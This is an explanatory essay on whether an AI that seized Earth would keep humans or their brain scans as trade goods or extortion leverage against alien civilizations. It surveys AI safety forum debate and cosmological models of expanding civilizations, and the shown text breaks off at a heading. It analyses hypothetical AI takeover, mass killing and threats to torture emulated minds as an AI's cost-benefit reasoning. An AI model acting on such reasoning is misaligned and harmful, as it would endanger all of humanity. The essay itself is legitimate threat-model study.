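# Would a misaligned AI keep humans as leverage against alien civilizations?

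## What is the idea, and who has argued about it?

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, think that a misaligned AI far more capable than humans could take control of Earth. They disagree about what would then happen to the people living there. Most of the debate is about events on Earth, such as whether the AI would need the land and sunlight, would fear a human comeback, or might care about people a little. A smaller part is about what could happen in space. An AI in control of Earth could spread to other stars and galaxies, and it might one day meet an alien civilization that has done the same. If that civilization cares about humans, they would have bargaining value to the AI even if it had no other use for them.

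In this scenario, a misaligned AI takes over and sets some humans aside while it turns the planet to its own purposes. They might be living people in a habitat, copies of human minds running on computers, or stored brain records, which are scans detailed enough that someone could later run the person from them. Nobody can make such a record today, but a far more capable AI perhaps could. Humans whom the AI keeps in any of these forms for later bargaining are its captives. The AI then expands for millions or billions of years, until it meets a counterparty, which is another civilization or the AI that runs it. The counterparty cares what happens to the captives, and the AI uses this to get something it wants, such as territory or energy.

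### Extortion and sale

A captor can profit from captives through extortion or a sale. In extortion, the captor demands a concession by threatening harm it would otherwise have no reason to cause. In a sale, someone pays the captor to hand the captives over or treat them well, and the captor doesn't threaten added harm.

Suppose the AI holds a single brain record, which takes 1 unit of resources to store, and the counterparty would give up to 100 units to have that person living safely in its own territory. If the AI hands the record over for 40 units, it has made a sale. It gains 39 units, and the counterparty gets something it values at 100 for 40. Without a deal, the AI would have kept the record in storage or erased it to free the space. It would be extortion if the AI instead threatened to run the record in agony unless the counterparty gave it 40 units. Running the record would take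 another 5 units and bring the AI nothing, so its only reason to do so would be that the counterparty would hate it. A counterparty that gives in ends up 40 units poorer than if it had never met the AI.

We can tell the two apart by asking what the AI would do with its captives if the counterparty did not exist. The wording of an offer doesn't always show this. "Pay, or I'll erase these records" is a threat if the AI would otherwise have kept them. If it stored them only in the hope of finding a buyer, it isn't making a threat, because it would have no reason to keep them once the buyer walked away.

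### The argument over selling humans

There is little direct discussion of the idea, and much of it is in comment threads on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers debate. One of the fuller exchanges follows Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. He argues that an AI indifferent to humans would kill everyone, partly because it could use the energy in the biosphere. Even if it left the biosphere alone, it would eventually enclose the sun or take it apart, and Earth would freeze. Humans might also build a second superintelligence that could rival the first. Soares doesn't think trade would save anyone, because an AI that can rearrange atoms could turn humans into better trading partners.

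This last point doesn't cover the alien scenario, because Soares treats humans as trading partners. If humans are instead the goods being traded, a better arrangement of the same atoms is no improvement, since the buyer wants humans.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote the first long reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He guessed that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. If so, he argued, even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the gain from using them as material. He pointed out that most human societies would give up more than a trillionth of what they have for many odd ends, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected people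 to die mainly for other reasons, such as rival AIs stripping Earth in a race to win a war, or a fairly weak AI killing people in order to take over. In those situations, an AI fighting for its survival may not stop to keep captives, however useful they might be in later bargaining with aliens.

Soares introduced the idea of alien buyers in a reply to Christiano, where he agreed that an AI might plausibly save human brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. But he wanted to explain first why an AI wouldn't just leave humans alone, because he said that people who ask why it would kill them have that question in mind, not aliens who would pay to put them in a zoo. Further down the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he was more skeptical. He listed the sale of stored brain states among several "galaxy-brained", or overly clever, reasons for survival and called them "relatively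 implausible", though he said he wasn't highly confident. Neither comment should carry much weight, because Soares said he had not thought hard about the matter. In his view, it didn't need much thought because a zoo and oblivion are both near-total losses compared with everything a surviving civilization could have done with the reachable universe.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on the long-term consequences of advanced AI, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, so it matters whether the prediction of death is right. He also argued that Soares had left out "the instrumental value for trade and science", meaning how useful humans could be to the AI for those purposes, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. This is a stronger objection than Christiano's,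 at least against the argument Soares was actually making. Soares had assumed an AI that is indifferent to humans, which excludes the possibility that it cares a little, but an indifferent AI could still keep humans to trade them. Shulman also responded to the fear of a rival superintelligence, arguing that posting several superintelligent guards over each human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

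Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a human zoo, then suggested a reason. There may be many alien civilizations, so some could care about humans even if the average one does not. The AI has only one set of preferences, which may or may not include humans, but it could look for a civilization that wants them and trade with it. This works only if the AI meets such a civilization.

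In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, first gave a rough 50% chance that a misaligned AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to perhaps 20%. His reasons included trade, and he thought the alien scenarios plausible enough that an AI should be expected to keep humans if doing so takes very few resources. His figures also depend on his definition of killing, which excludes freezing everyone's brains and reviving the people later.

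He returned to the subject in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Redwood Research published during the debate over the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. That motive could come from the AI's own preferences or from outsiders who reward it for doing so, including through "causal trade with aliens that the AI ends up encountering". He also lists acausal trade, which means bargains with beings the AI never meets. That is a different question, because each side has to act on a prediction of the other without any contact.

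Greenblatt's 85% covers every source of motive together. He gives no separate figure for aliens, so the number doesn't measure his confidence in a trade with them. A commenter on Redwood Research's page tried to split the figure up, and gave 5–10% to trade with aliens, with and without contact. The commenter doubted that general benevolence would be enough, because the aliens would have to regret the absence of humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for.

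A second commenter's objection, on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, was that an AI that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to them, as the commenter thought Greenblatt had assumed. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents fills the pantry with peaches rather than giving 1% of it to apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly likes having humans around may still prefer one more galaxy of whatever it likes best. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant that the AI would be willing to devote that small share to humans. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans at all.

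The objection works well against small kindnesses but is much weaker against trade. The peach-lover will stock apples if a neighbour pays six dollars for each. An AI that wants only paperclips, with no taste for variety and no soft spot for its creators, will keep humans if it expects to get more paperclips that way. So the sale argument depends rather little on the AI's character and a good deal on the neighbours.

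Soares replies that this outcome looks too specific to deserve a high probability, and that most versions of it involve what most people would call death, such as an AI killing a person and keeping a scan. He also asks what survival would mean if the AI sold the same person several times, if the copy first woke in an alien zoo billions of years later, or if the buyers altered the mind before running it. In his notes, Greenblatt also counts scanning someone without consent as death, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. So the two mostly disagree about the probability, which neither has worked out in any detail.

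In a 2024 debate, Soares and Greenblatt argued about whether civilizations that the AI never meets could pay it to spare humans. Soares, whose comments are collected in LessWrong's *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, doubted that such distant offers would count for much, and wrote that the fate of saved human minds is "more about whether aliens buy copies". Greenblatt answered that copying a mind costs nothing, so one buyer need not deprive another. He also raised the possibility, though he doubted it, that some aliens would pay a lot to use the captives in their own rituals, in which case not every buyer would wish humans well.

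Nearly all of this discussion is about selling humans. People have hardly debated extortion, the uglier half of the scenario, in public. It gets a few sentences at most, as when Greenblatt notes in passing that an AI might harm humans to carry out a threat.

### What would have to be true

For captives to be worth keeping, five things have to hold.

1. The AI meets another civilization.
2. That civilization, or the AI that runs it, cares about humans, or about suffering in general.
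3. It responds by paying a price or by giving in to a threat.
4. Humans work better for the purpose than whatever else the AI could offer or threaten, such as human-like minds made to order.
5. The expected gain is larger than the cost of keeping them.

The first four feed into the fifth, which can be put as an inequality. The AI keeps captives if

$$P(\text{meets}) \times P(\text{cares} \mid \text{meets}) \times P(\text{pays} \mid \text{cares}) \times G > C,$$

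where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, $C$ is the cost of keeping the captives, and $G$ is the extra gain from having real humans rather than the best substitute. If each of the three probabilities were one in ten, their product would be one in a thousand, and the gain would have to exceed a thousand times the cost. That sounds like a lot to ask. It may not be, if captives are cheap enough, which is why nobody can dismiss the idea just by pointing out that every step is doubtful.

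The second and fourth conditions are hard to satisfy together. A counterparty that objects to all suffering is perhaps easier to find than one that cares about humans, but it gives the AI little reason to keep humans in particular, since the AI could threaten to harm any mind that can suffer. A counterparty that wants the original humans and will accept no imitation makes $G$ large, but is presumably much rarer.

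The probabilities in the inequality are the AI's own estimates, and it has to make them early. It would decide whether to preserve anyone around the time of the takeover, perhaps billions of years before meeting any aliens, when it may know little more about them than humans do now. Keeping brain records unnecessarily is also the easier mistake to correct, because the AI can erase them at any time. If it destroys every human and every record, it cannot get the originals back when a buyer turns up.

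## How do models estimate the number of expanding civilizations?

The first probability in the inequality is the chance that the AI meets an alien civilization. That depends on how many expanding civilizations there are, meaning societies or AIs that spread from star to star and galaxy to galaxy and keep what they reach. A civilization that fills whole galaxies should be easy to see, and one that started close enough and early enough would have taken the Milky Way before humans evolved. Nobody has ever seen such a civilization, and Earth is untouched, which limits how common they can be.

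### Olson's growing spheres

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, published the first calculation of this kind that allows for the expansion of the universe. He borrowed its mathematics from physicists who study how bubbles of a new phase form at random points and grow until they fill space, much as steam does in boiling water. In his model, civilizations start at random places and send self-copying probes in every direction at a steady speed. Each one becomes a growing sphere. The fraction of space that nobody has reached by time $t$ is

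$$g(t) = \exp\left[-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'\right].$$

Here $f(t')$ is the appearance rate, the number of expanding civilizations that start per unit of volume and time, and $V(t',t)$ is the volume that a civilization starting at $t'$ has covered by $t$. The integral is the expected number of civilizations that started near enough and early enough to reach a given point by $t$. About 37% of space is still empty if that number is 1, and about 5% if it is 3.

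The volume a civilization fills grows with the cube of its expansion speed, so making every civilization ten times slower has the same effect on the filled fraction as making them a thousand times rarer. In one illustrative case, Olson assumed that civilizations expand at half the speed of light and that about one appears per billion years in a cube of space 4.6 billion light-years on a side. Even at that low rate, the universe would be 88% full today.

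That case was only an example, because nobody knew the true rate. In a later paper, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2018) used the date of humanity's arrival to narrow it down. A species like ours can only evolve in a galaxy that nobody has taken. If expanding civilizations were common, they would have filled space long ago, nearly all human-like species would have appeared before then, and humans would be extreme latecomers. Olson assumed that humans arrived at the average date, or one or two standard deviations after it, and solved for the appearance rate that fits each case. He repeated this for nine expansion speeds and three assumptions about when life can arise, which gave 81 scenarios.

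At a typical estimated rate, a region holding perhaps a hundred million large galaxies produces one expanding civilization in a billion years. In many scenarios, including every one with expansion at 90% of light speed, an observer on Earth should expect to see fewer than one expanding civilization, however good the telescope. Olson (2018) points out in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* that this can be true even when such civilizations already fill a substantial fraction of the universe.

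This method assumes that expanding civilizations exist when it estimates their rate, and the date of humanity's arrival alone doesn't show that they do. In Olson's baseline model without expanding civilizations, intelligent life arrives on average 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion years. Humans arrived at about 13.8 billion years, which is only slightly earlier than average and so not surprising. Olson accepts that his results are also consistent with there being no expanding civilizations.

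### Hard steps

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that humans appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history and that expanding civilizations explain why. The argument starts from an idea the physicist Brandon Carter put forward in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life, but Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence needs to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, and that Earth is a rare exception where it happened in time.

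Carter explained this by proposing hard steps, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Commonly proposed hard steps include the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans.

Suppose a hard step takes $a$ years on average, and a planet has only $T$ years, with $T$ much smaller than $a$. The chance that the step happens in time is about $T/a$. If $n$ such steps must happen in order, the chance is roughly

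$$P \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\;a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}.$$

Each step contributes a factor of $T/a_i$, and the $n!$ is there because the steps must happen in one particular order. Two steps that take 100 billion years each have about a 1 in 800 chance of both happening, in order, within 5 billion years. Within 10 billion years, the chance is 1 in 200, four times as high. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, because a cell usually needs several unlikely mutations to become cancerous. They have confirmed the power law in the ages at which people fall ill.

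The model can also be used to estimate the number of hard steps, $n$. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they fall at roughly even intervals, however much they differ in difficulty. Each interval, including the time left over at the end, averages $T/(n+1)$. Hanson and colleagues take Earth's window, $T$, as 5.4 billion years and estimate $n$ from two intervals. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left before Earth becomes uninhabitable for it, which implies 3.9 hard steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12.5. They use a middle value of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12.

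Two intervals that disagree by a factor of three are weak support for this estimate, but the middle value agrees with Carter's own revision. He had first proposed one or two steps, assuming that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. Later climate models cut the remaining time sharply, which makes our arrival look later in the habitable window and so raises the count. Carter (2007) put the number at five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*.

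### Why an early arrival suggests a deadline

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some of them by a factor of two thousand. Under the power law with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable a hundred times longer than Earth has a trillion times the chance of producing a civilization. So if the planets of small, long-lived stars can host life, nearly all civilizations should appear around those stars in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should arrive after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

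Hanson and colleagues find that humans are early, and Olson doesn't, because Olson's baseline closes each planet's window after 6 billion years. That leaves out the long-lived planets that make humans look early. Those planets may be hostile to life, since small stars flare and planets close to them can end up with one side always facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this rules out only life that follows a path much like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by ocean, for instance, and most of these problems would matter little there.

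They explain why humans seem to have appeared so early by proposing a deadline. If expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, a species can evolve in empty space only before those civilizations arrive. The far future may have plenty of habitable planets, but expanding civilizations would already have claimed them. Humans would then not be unusually early among species that evolve in unclaimed space.

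The grabby aliens model describes expanding, or "grabby", civilizations with three numbers. Two of these are the power $n$ and a time constant that sets how often the civilizations appear. The model estimates the time constant by treating today as a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin, because humans might soon start one. The estimate is meant to hold even if humans never do, just as someone on a strange planet could judge its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.

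The third is the speed of expansion, which they estimate from the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. In their simulations, these civilizations already hold between a third and a half of the universe, on average, when a new one appears. From Earth, those regions would typically look much larger than the full moon, so it seems odd that we see none.

High expansion speeds would explain why we see no alien civilizations. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, light from a civilization that starts a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach us. If the civilization spreads at a tenth of light speed, its probes arrive 9 billion years after its light, and anyone here could see it coming during that time. At 90% of light speed, the gap is only about 110 million years. A fast civilization has already occupied almost every place from which it could be seen, and species like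 ours don't evolve in occupied places. An empty sky is therefore quite likely if expansion is fast and unlikely if it is slow. Hanson and colleagues find that the empty sky is strong evidence against speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

From these three numbers, they estimate that about one galaxy in a million gives rise to an expanding civilization. By the same estimate, these civilizations now hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If that is right, an AI that leaves Earth will meet other expanding civilizations after hundreds of millions to a couple of billion years.

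### Kipping's formula

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) argues that these models require too many assumptions at once, so anyone who doubts one can dismiss the whole result. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued in the 1970s and 1980s that self-copying probes could cross the galaxy so quickly that their absence here shows nobody in it ever launched them. Kipping extends this argument to the whole universe with just three parameters and without using hard steps.

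He speaks of galaxies becoming "infected", by which he means only that something self-spreading takes them over and stops them producing observers like us. The fraction of galaxies filled by time $t$ is

$$f(t) = 1 - \exp\left[-\lambda\left(t - t_{\text{start}} + n_G\int_{t_{\text{start}}}^{t}\tfrac{4}{3}\pi\, r(t')^3\,dt'\right)\right], \qquad r(t') = u\int_{t'}^{t}\frac{ds}{a(s)}.$$

The three parameters are:

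- $\lambda$, the spawn rate, which is how often an average galaxy produces a new wave of expansion
- $u$, the speed of the wave
- $t_{\text{start}}$, the earliest time at which a wave can begin.

The other two quantities come from astronomy. They are the number of galaxies per unit of volume, $n_G$, and the scale factor, $a$, which measures how much the universe has expanded.

The product of $\lambda$ and the elapsed time $t - t_{\text{start}}$ is the expected number of waves that begin inside the galaxy itself. The rest of the exponent covers waves from elsewhere. The comoving distance (distance with cosmic expansion factored out) that a wave starting at $t'$ has travelled by time $t$ is $r(t')$, so any wave that began at $t'$ within that distance of the galaxy has arrived by time $t$. Multiplying the volume of a sphere of that radius, $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3$, by $\lambda n_G$ gives the rate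 at which waves begin inside it, and the integral over $t'$ adds up all possible starting times. One minus the exponential is the chance that at least one wave has reached the galaxy.

Kipping solves for the spawn rate at which half the universe is full today. He uses two starting times. The cautious one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which is the age of the universe when the oldest known rocky planets formed plus the 4.5 billion years Earth needed to produce humans. The other is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows for rocky planets having formed much earlier than the oldest ones found so far.

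| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Spawn rate per galaxy per billion years | Share of galaxies that ever start a wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 240,000 |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in a million |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in a billion |

At these rates, the elapsed-time term is negligible, so almost every full galaxy was filled by a civilization expanding from outside it. The universe also goes from empty to full abruptly as the rate rises. At ten times the rate that fills half the universe, 99.9% of it is full, and at a hundredth of that rate, less than 1% is. Since nobody knows the true rate to within many factors of ten, a nearly empty or nearly full universe seems more likely than a half-full one, at least before we account for our own existence.

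Kipping's estimate of one in a billion seems to conflict with the one in a million of Hanson and colleagues, who also expect fast expansion. The true gap is even wider, because Hanson and colleagues include many small galaxies and so count about seven times as many galaxies in the same volume. The gap is mainly due to timing. With six hard steps, civilizations appear late and close together, so each has little time to grow before it meets a neighbour, and it takes a great many to fill half the universe. Kipping assumes a constant rate, so the earliest waves can spread for up to 9 billion years and a few are enough to fill the same share.

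The formula calculates the filled fraction from a spawn rate, but it doesn't estimate the spawn rate. That makes it easier to defend than the model of Hanson and colleagues, but less useful to an AI deciding whether to expect alien civilizations.

### Were the steps really hard?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to hard steps. People usually consider a transition hard because it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argue that it may have happened many times, with most of the evidence now gone. For example, plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists long treated that event as unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing around 100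 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody could have learned from fossils that a second capture had occurred.

A transition may also look unique because the first lineage to make it prevented others from doing so. Once oxygen-releasing bacteria had spread across the planet, they could have outcompeted any newcomer that was still evolving the same ability. They also changed the atmosphere so much that life probably could not originate in it today.

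That leaves Carter's original puzzle of why humans arrived so late in Earth's habitable period. Mills and colleagues answer that Earth couldn't support humans until late in its history. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level, and open fires need nearly 90%. Oxygen became reliably that high only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for people for roughly the last 9% of its history. On this view, slow geological change determined the timing, and evolution followed fairly promptly each time conditions allowed.

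This seriously weakens the estimate of $n$. Hanson and colleagues allowed for such delays and note that long ones shorten the effective window and lower the power $n$, but the effect could be large. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and closes in 1.1 billion years, most of it is still ahead of us, and their method implies less than one hard step within it. With few or no hard steps, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage, and a deadline is no longer needed to explain our early arrival.

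Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They accept that the rise of oxygen might have been unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. If their view is correct, species like ours are more common, which makes it harder to explain why none of them has colonized the Milky Way. Suppose every galaxy had produced just one technological civilization by now. By Kipping's figures, if more than one in a million of them had launched probes at a tenth of light speed, over half the universe would already be full. So the critique removes one reason to believe that expanding civilizations exist, but it doesn't change the upper limit on their number.

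### Could expansion be hard to see?

The models also assume that we would notice an expanding civilization. Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a civilization run by careful AI would spread without rebuilding galaxies. It would send small probes to observe, store knowledge and preserve life, and would tightly control their copying. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar panels in space could collect in several hours. Such probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, less than 0.1% of its age.

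If expansion looks like this, we can't infer its speed from an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues conclude that their model would still hold as long as we would notice being inside someone's territory, but that they could no longer rule out slow expansion. Kipping's model doesn't require the regions to be visible. Both models fail, however, if a civilization can own a galaxy and leave its planets alone, because humans could then have evolved inside its territory without knowing it.

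Ivliev doubts this has happened here. He thinks even a quiet civilization would have left traces in or near the Solar System, and he takes their absence as evidence that no old civilization arose close enough to reach it. That inference is weak because people could easily have missed a small dormant probe. His argument that expansion takes few resources is stronger, and it bears on a more basic doubt about the models.

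### Would anyone expand?

Advanced civilizations might stay at home because they turn inward to computation, limit their own growth, or fear that self-copying probes would get out of hand. Any of these reasons could apply to most civilizations, but to keep the universe empty it would have to apply to nearly all of them. Olson (2020) points out in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that a civilization stays home only if everyone in it agrees to, because a single decision to launch one self-copying craft is enough to start expansion.

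Expansion also doesn't require anyone to want it. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, imagines that advanced aliens tend to be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain". Some of them might still carelessly build a superintelligent AI. More resources help with almost any goal, so the AI would probably keep expanding unless its builders had designed it to hold back. One such AI could fill more space than all the non-expanding civilizations combined.

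This is a good answer to anyone who thinks wisdom or contentment would keep civilizations small. It doesn't show that expanding civilizations are common, because our own existence still limits how common they can be. The easier it is for a technological species to start expanding, by choice or by accident, the rarer such species must be. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if even one other technological species has ever lived in the Milky Way, fewer than about one in ten thousand go on to expand.

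The doubt is also weaker in this scenario, which already assumes that a misaligned AI from Earth spreads to other galaxies. If it can, then the technology for doing so works, and at least one species has carelessly released an AI that uses it. That makes it more likely that other species have done the same, though not so often that one of their AIs reached the Milky Way first.

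## Does our own existence show that the AI would meet anyone?

Earth is the only planet we know of that has produced a technological civilization, but nobody could have found themselves on a planet that hadn't, so our existence is hard to interpret as evidence about other civilizations. Reasoning from this kind of evidence is called anthropic reasoning, and philosophers have never agreed on its rules. Two of the main proposed rules, applied to the same astronomy, lead to opposite answers about whether an AI from Earth would meet another civilization.

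### Two rules, two answers

The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells us to reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers who might have existed. A hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers in our position that it predicts. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells us to reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who do exist, within some chosen group called the reference class. A hypothesis then gains weight in proportion to the share of that group who are in our position. For a possible universe $U$,

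$$P_{\text{SIA}}(U \mid \text{us}) \propto P(U)\,N_{\text{us}}(U), \qquad P_{\text{SSA}}(U \mid \text{us}) \propto P(U)\,\frac{N_{\text{us}}(U)}{N_{\text{class}}(U)},$$

where $N_{\text{us}}$ counts the observers in our position and $N_{\text{class}}$ counts everyone in the reference class.

Suppose the universe is either crowded or nearly empty, and the two are equally likely before we consider our own existence. The crowded universe produces 10,000 civilizations, of which 1,000 are in our position, meaning that they arise about when we did, on a planet like Earth, and see nobody else. The nearly empty universe produces one civilization, which is also in our position. If we count each civilization as one observer, SIA favours the crowded universe by 1,000 to 1. SSA favours the nearly empty one by 10 to 1, because its only civilization is in our position, compared with a tenth of those in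 the crowded universe. The chance that the universe is crowded is therefore 99.9% under SIA and 9% under SSA.

SSA gives a different answer if planets around long-lived stars can support life. The emptier universe might then produce another 999 civilizations over trillions of years, too late and too far apart to meet. In the crowded universe, expanding civilizations would have taken those planets long before these later civilizations could arise. Only one in 1,000 civilizations in the emptier universe would now be in our position, so SSA would favour the crowded universe by 100 to 1. This is a simplified version of the deadline argument made by Hanson and colleagues.

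SIA avoids this sensitivity, but it has another awkward consequence. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells physicists they needn't test two theories, because one predicts a trillion times more observers and must therefore be right. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies this logic to the idea that life spreads between stars. If universes where life can spread this way contain a billion times more civilizations, we probably live in one. Many people find it hard to believe that anyone could learn this much about biology without biological evidence.

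### Cook's model

Tristan Cook applied both rules to one detailed model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). The model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, the fraction of civilizations that expand, and how fast they do so.

Cook chose his starting probabilities, or prior, to resemble those in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018). They argued that the absence of visible aliens is puzzling only to people who are overconfident about how often life arises. When they accounted for the uncertainty, they found a large chance of little or no alien life. Cook's middle prior gives roughly even odds that a region the size of the observable universe produces at least one civilization as advanced as ours. He also tried a more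 optimistic prior, with fewer hard steps, and a more pessimistic one, with more.

The evidence is that we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and has about another billion left, and that we see no expanding civilizations. After taking this into account, he calculated the chance that we are alone in the observable universe:

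| Prior | SIA | SSA, counting only civilizations that have not expanded | SSA, also counting observers in expanding civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about life | under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Middle | under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Pessimistic about life | under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours universes with as many civilizations like ours as possible. That number is limited, because too many expanding civilizations would have filled space before we could evolve. SIA therefore puts most of the probability on universes just below that limit, where we see no other civilizations yet but some are expanding towards us.

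SIA also favours universes in which few civilizations expand, since those that do can only reduce the number of observers like us. An AI that has already begun to spread from Earth knows that it got that far, so it should count only the civilizations like ours that produce an expander, even if SIA could make its spread seem unlikely beforehand. Cook calculated this weighting for a different purpose, and the chance of being alone was still under 0.1%.

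For an AI deciding whether to keep captives, the disagreement matters less than it appears from the table. Under SSA with the middle prior, there is a 15% chance that alien civilizations exist somewhere else in the observable universe. The chance that any are close enough to meet is somewhat lower, because only about 4.5% of that volume is within our reach. Switching from SIA to SSA therefore divides the first probability in the inequality by perhaps ten. If keeping captives takes few enough resources to be worthwhile when a meeting is nearly certain, it might still be worthwhile when the chance is one in ten.

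### The dispute with Hanson

Cook's SSA result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who had used SSA without naming it and concluded that expanding civilizations are on their way. Cook thinks they switched reference classes partway through. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth, but then compared us with all civilizations, including those around stars that last thousands of times longer, to show that we are early.

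Cook argues that the puzzle disappears if we use either class consistently. Among planets like Earth, the timing suggests between three and eight hard steps, but we aren't especially early, because such planets stop producing civilizations fairly soon after star formation ends. Among all planets, we are early only if there are many hard steps and some planets stay habitable for a very long time. Finding ourselves on Earth now is strong evidence against that combination.

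Hanson (2022) replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this largely repeats his own point, since he had offered the deadline as an alternative to few hard steps or short-lived habitable planets. He also objected to the priors. The three versions have medians of zero, one and three hard steps, and a median maximum habitable time of about 10 billion years, although he puts the median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion years. He argued that an analysis can't show that long-lived planets and many hard steps are incompatible if it starts by nearly ruling out both.

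Cook had also tried a prior in which the maximum lifetime of habitable planets had a median of 500 billion years. The evidence still pulled the median down to 7 billion, and left a 60% chance of fewer than one expanding civilization per observable universe. Hanson took this as support for his side, because there is no deadline where civilizations are that rare, so short-lived habitable planets are the only remaining explanation for when we appeared. He accepted that SSA counts somewhat against long-lived habitable planets even with a deadline, because there would be more of them we could have found ourselves on. But he called that effect weak, since it grows only tenfold for every hundredfold increase in the maximum lifetime.

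In reply, Cook conceded that his prior on hard steps had been naive because it ignored evidence from the history of evolution, but he still thought a deadline explains too little. Suppose the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and expanding civilizations fill it by 20 billion. A long-lived planet then has 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as Earth had. With six hard steps, it is $3^6$, or 729, times more likely than Earth to produce one, so we should still expect to find ourselves on such a planet. A deadline also requires enough expanding civilizations to fill space soon, but not so many that they would have filled it already, and few combinations of the model's parameter values meet both conditions. In one example from a simplified model, a universe with about 5,200 expanding civilizations fitted our position 10,000 times worse than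 one with shorter-lived planets and almost no expanding civilizations.

Cook is more convincing than Hanson on whether a deadline fully explains our date, though Hanson is right that the result depended heavily on the priors. The remaining question is largely one for astronomers. Cook agrees that if we were certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, SSA would make expanding civilizations likely in our future. If they can't, or if Mills and colleagues are right that there were few hard steps, our date needs no special explanation and SSA gives little reason to expect to meet other civilizations.

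SSA also has a problem that astronomy can't solve. In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) points out that civilizations filling millions of galaxies should contain far more observers than all the young planets combined. If we can ask why we don't live around a red dwarf, the small, dim kind of star that lasts longest, we can also ask why we don't live in one of those civilizations. The reasoning that led Hanson and colleagues to expect expanding civilizations then counts against the existence of such civilizations. Leaving their inhabitants out of the reference class avoids this problem, but Barta sees no principled reason to exclude them while including observers around red dwarfs.

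Barta considers one escape that fits the misaligned-AI scenario rather well, though he finds it unappealing. Expanding civilizations might consist of automated machinery with few or no conscious observers, in which case we would have no reason to expect to be in one. An AI from Earth might still meet many of them and bargain with whatever runs them.

### Finnveden's calculation

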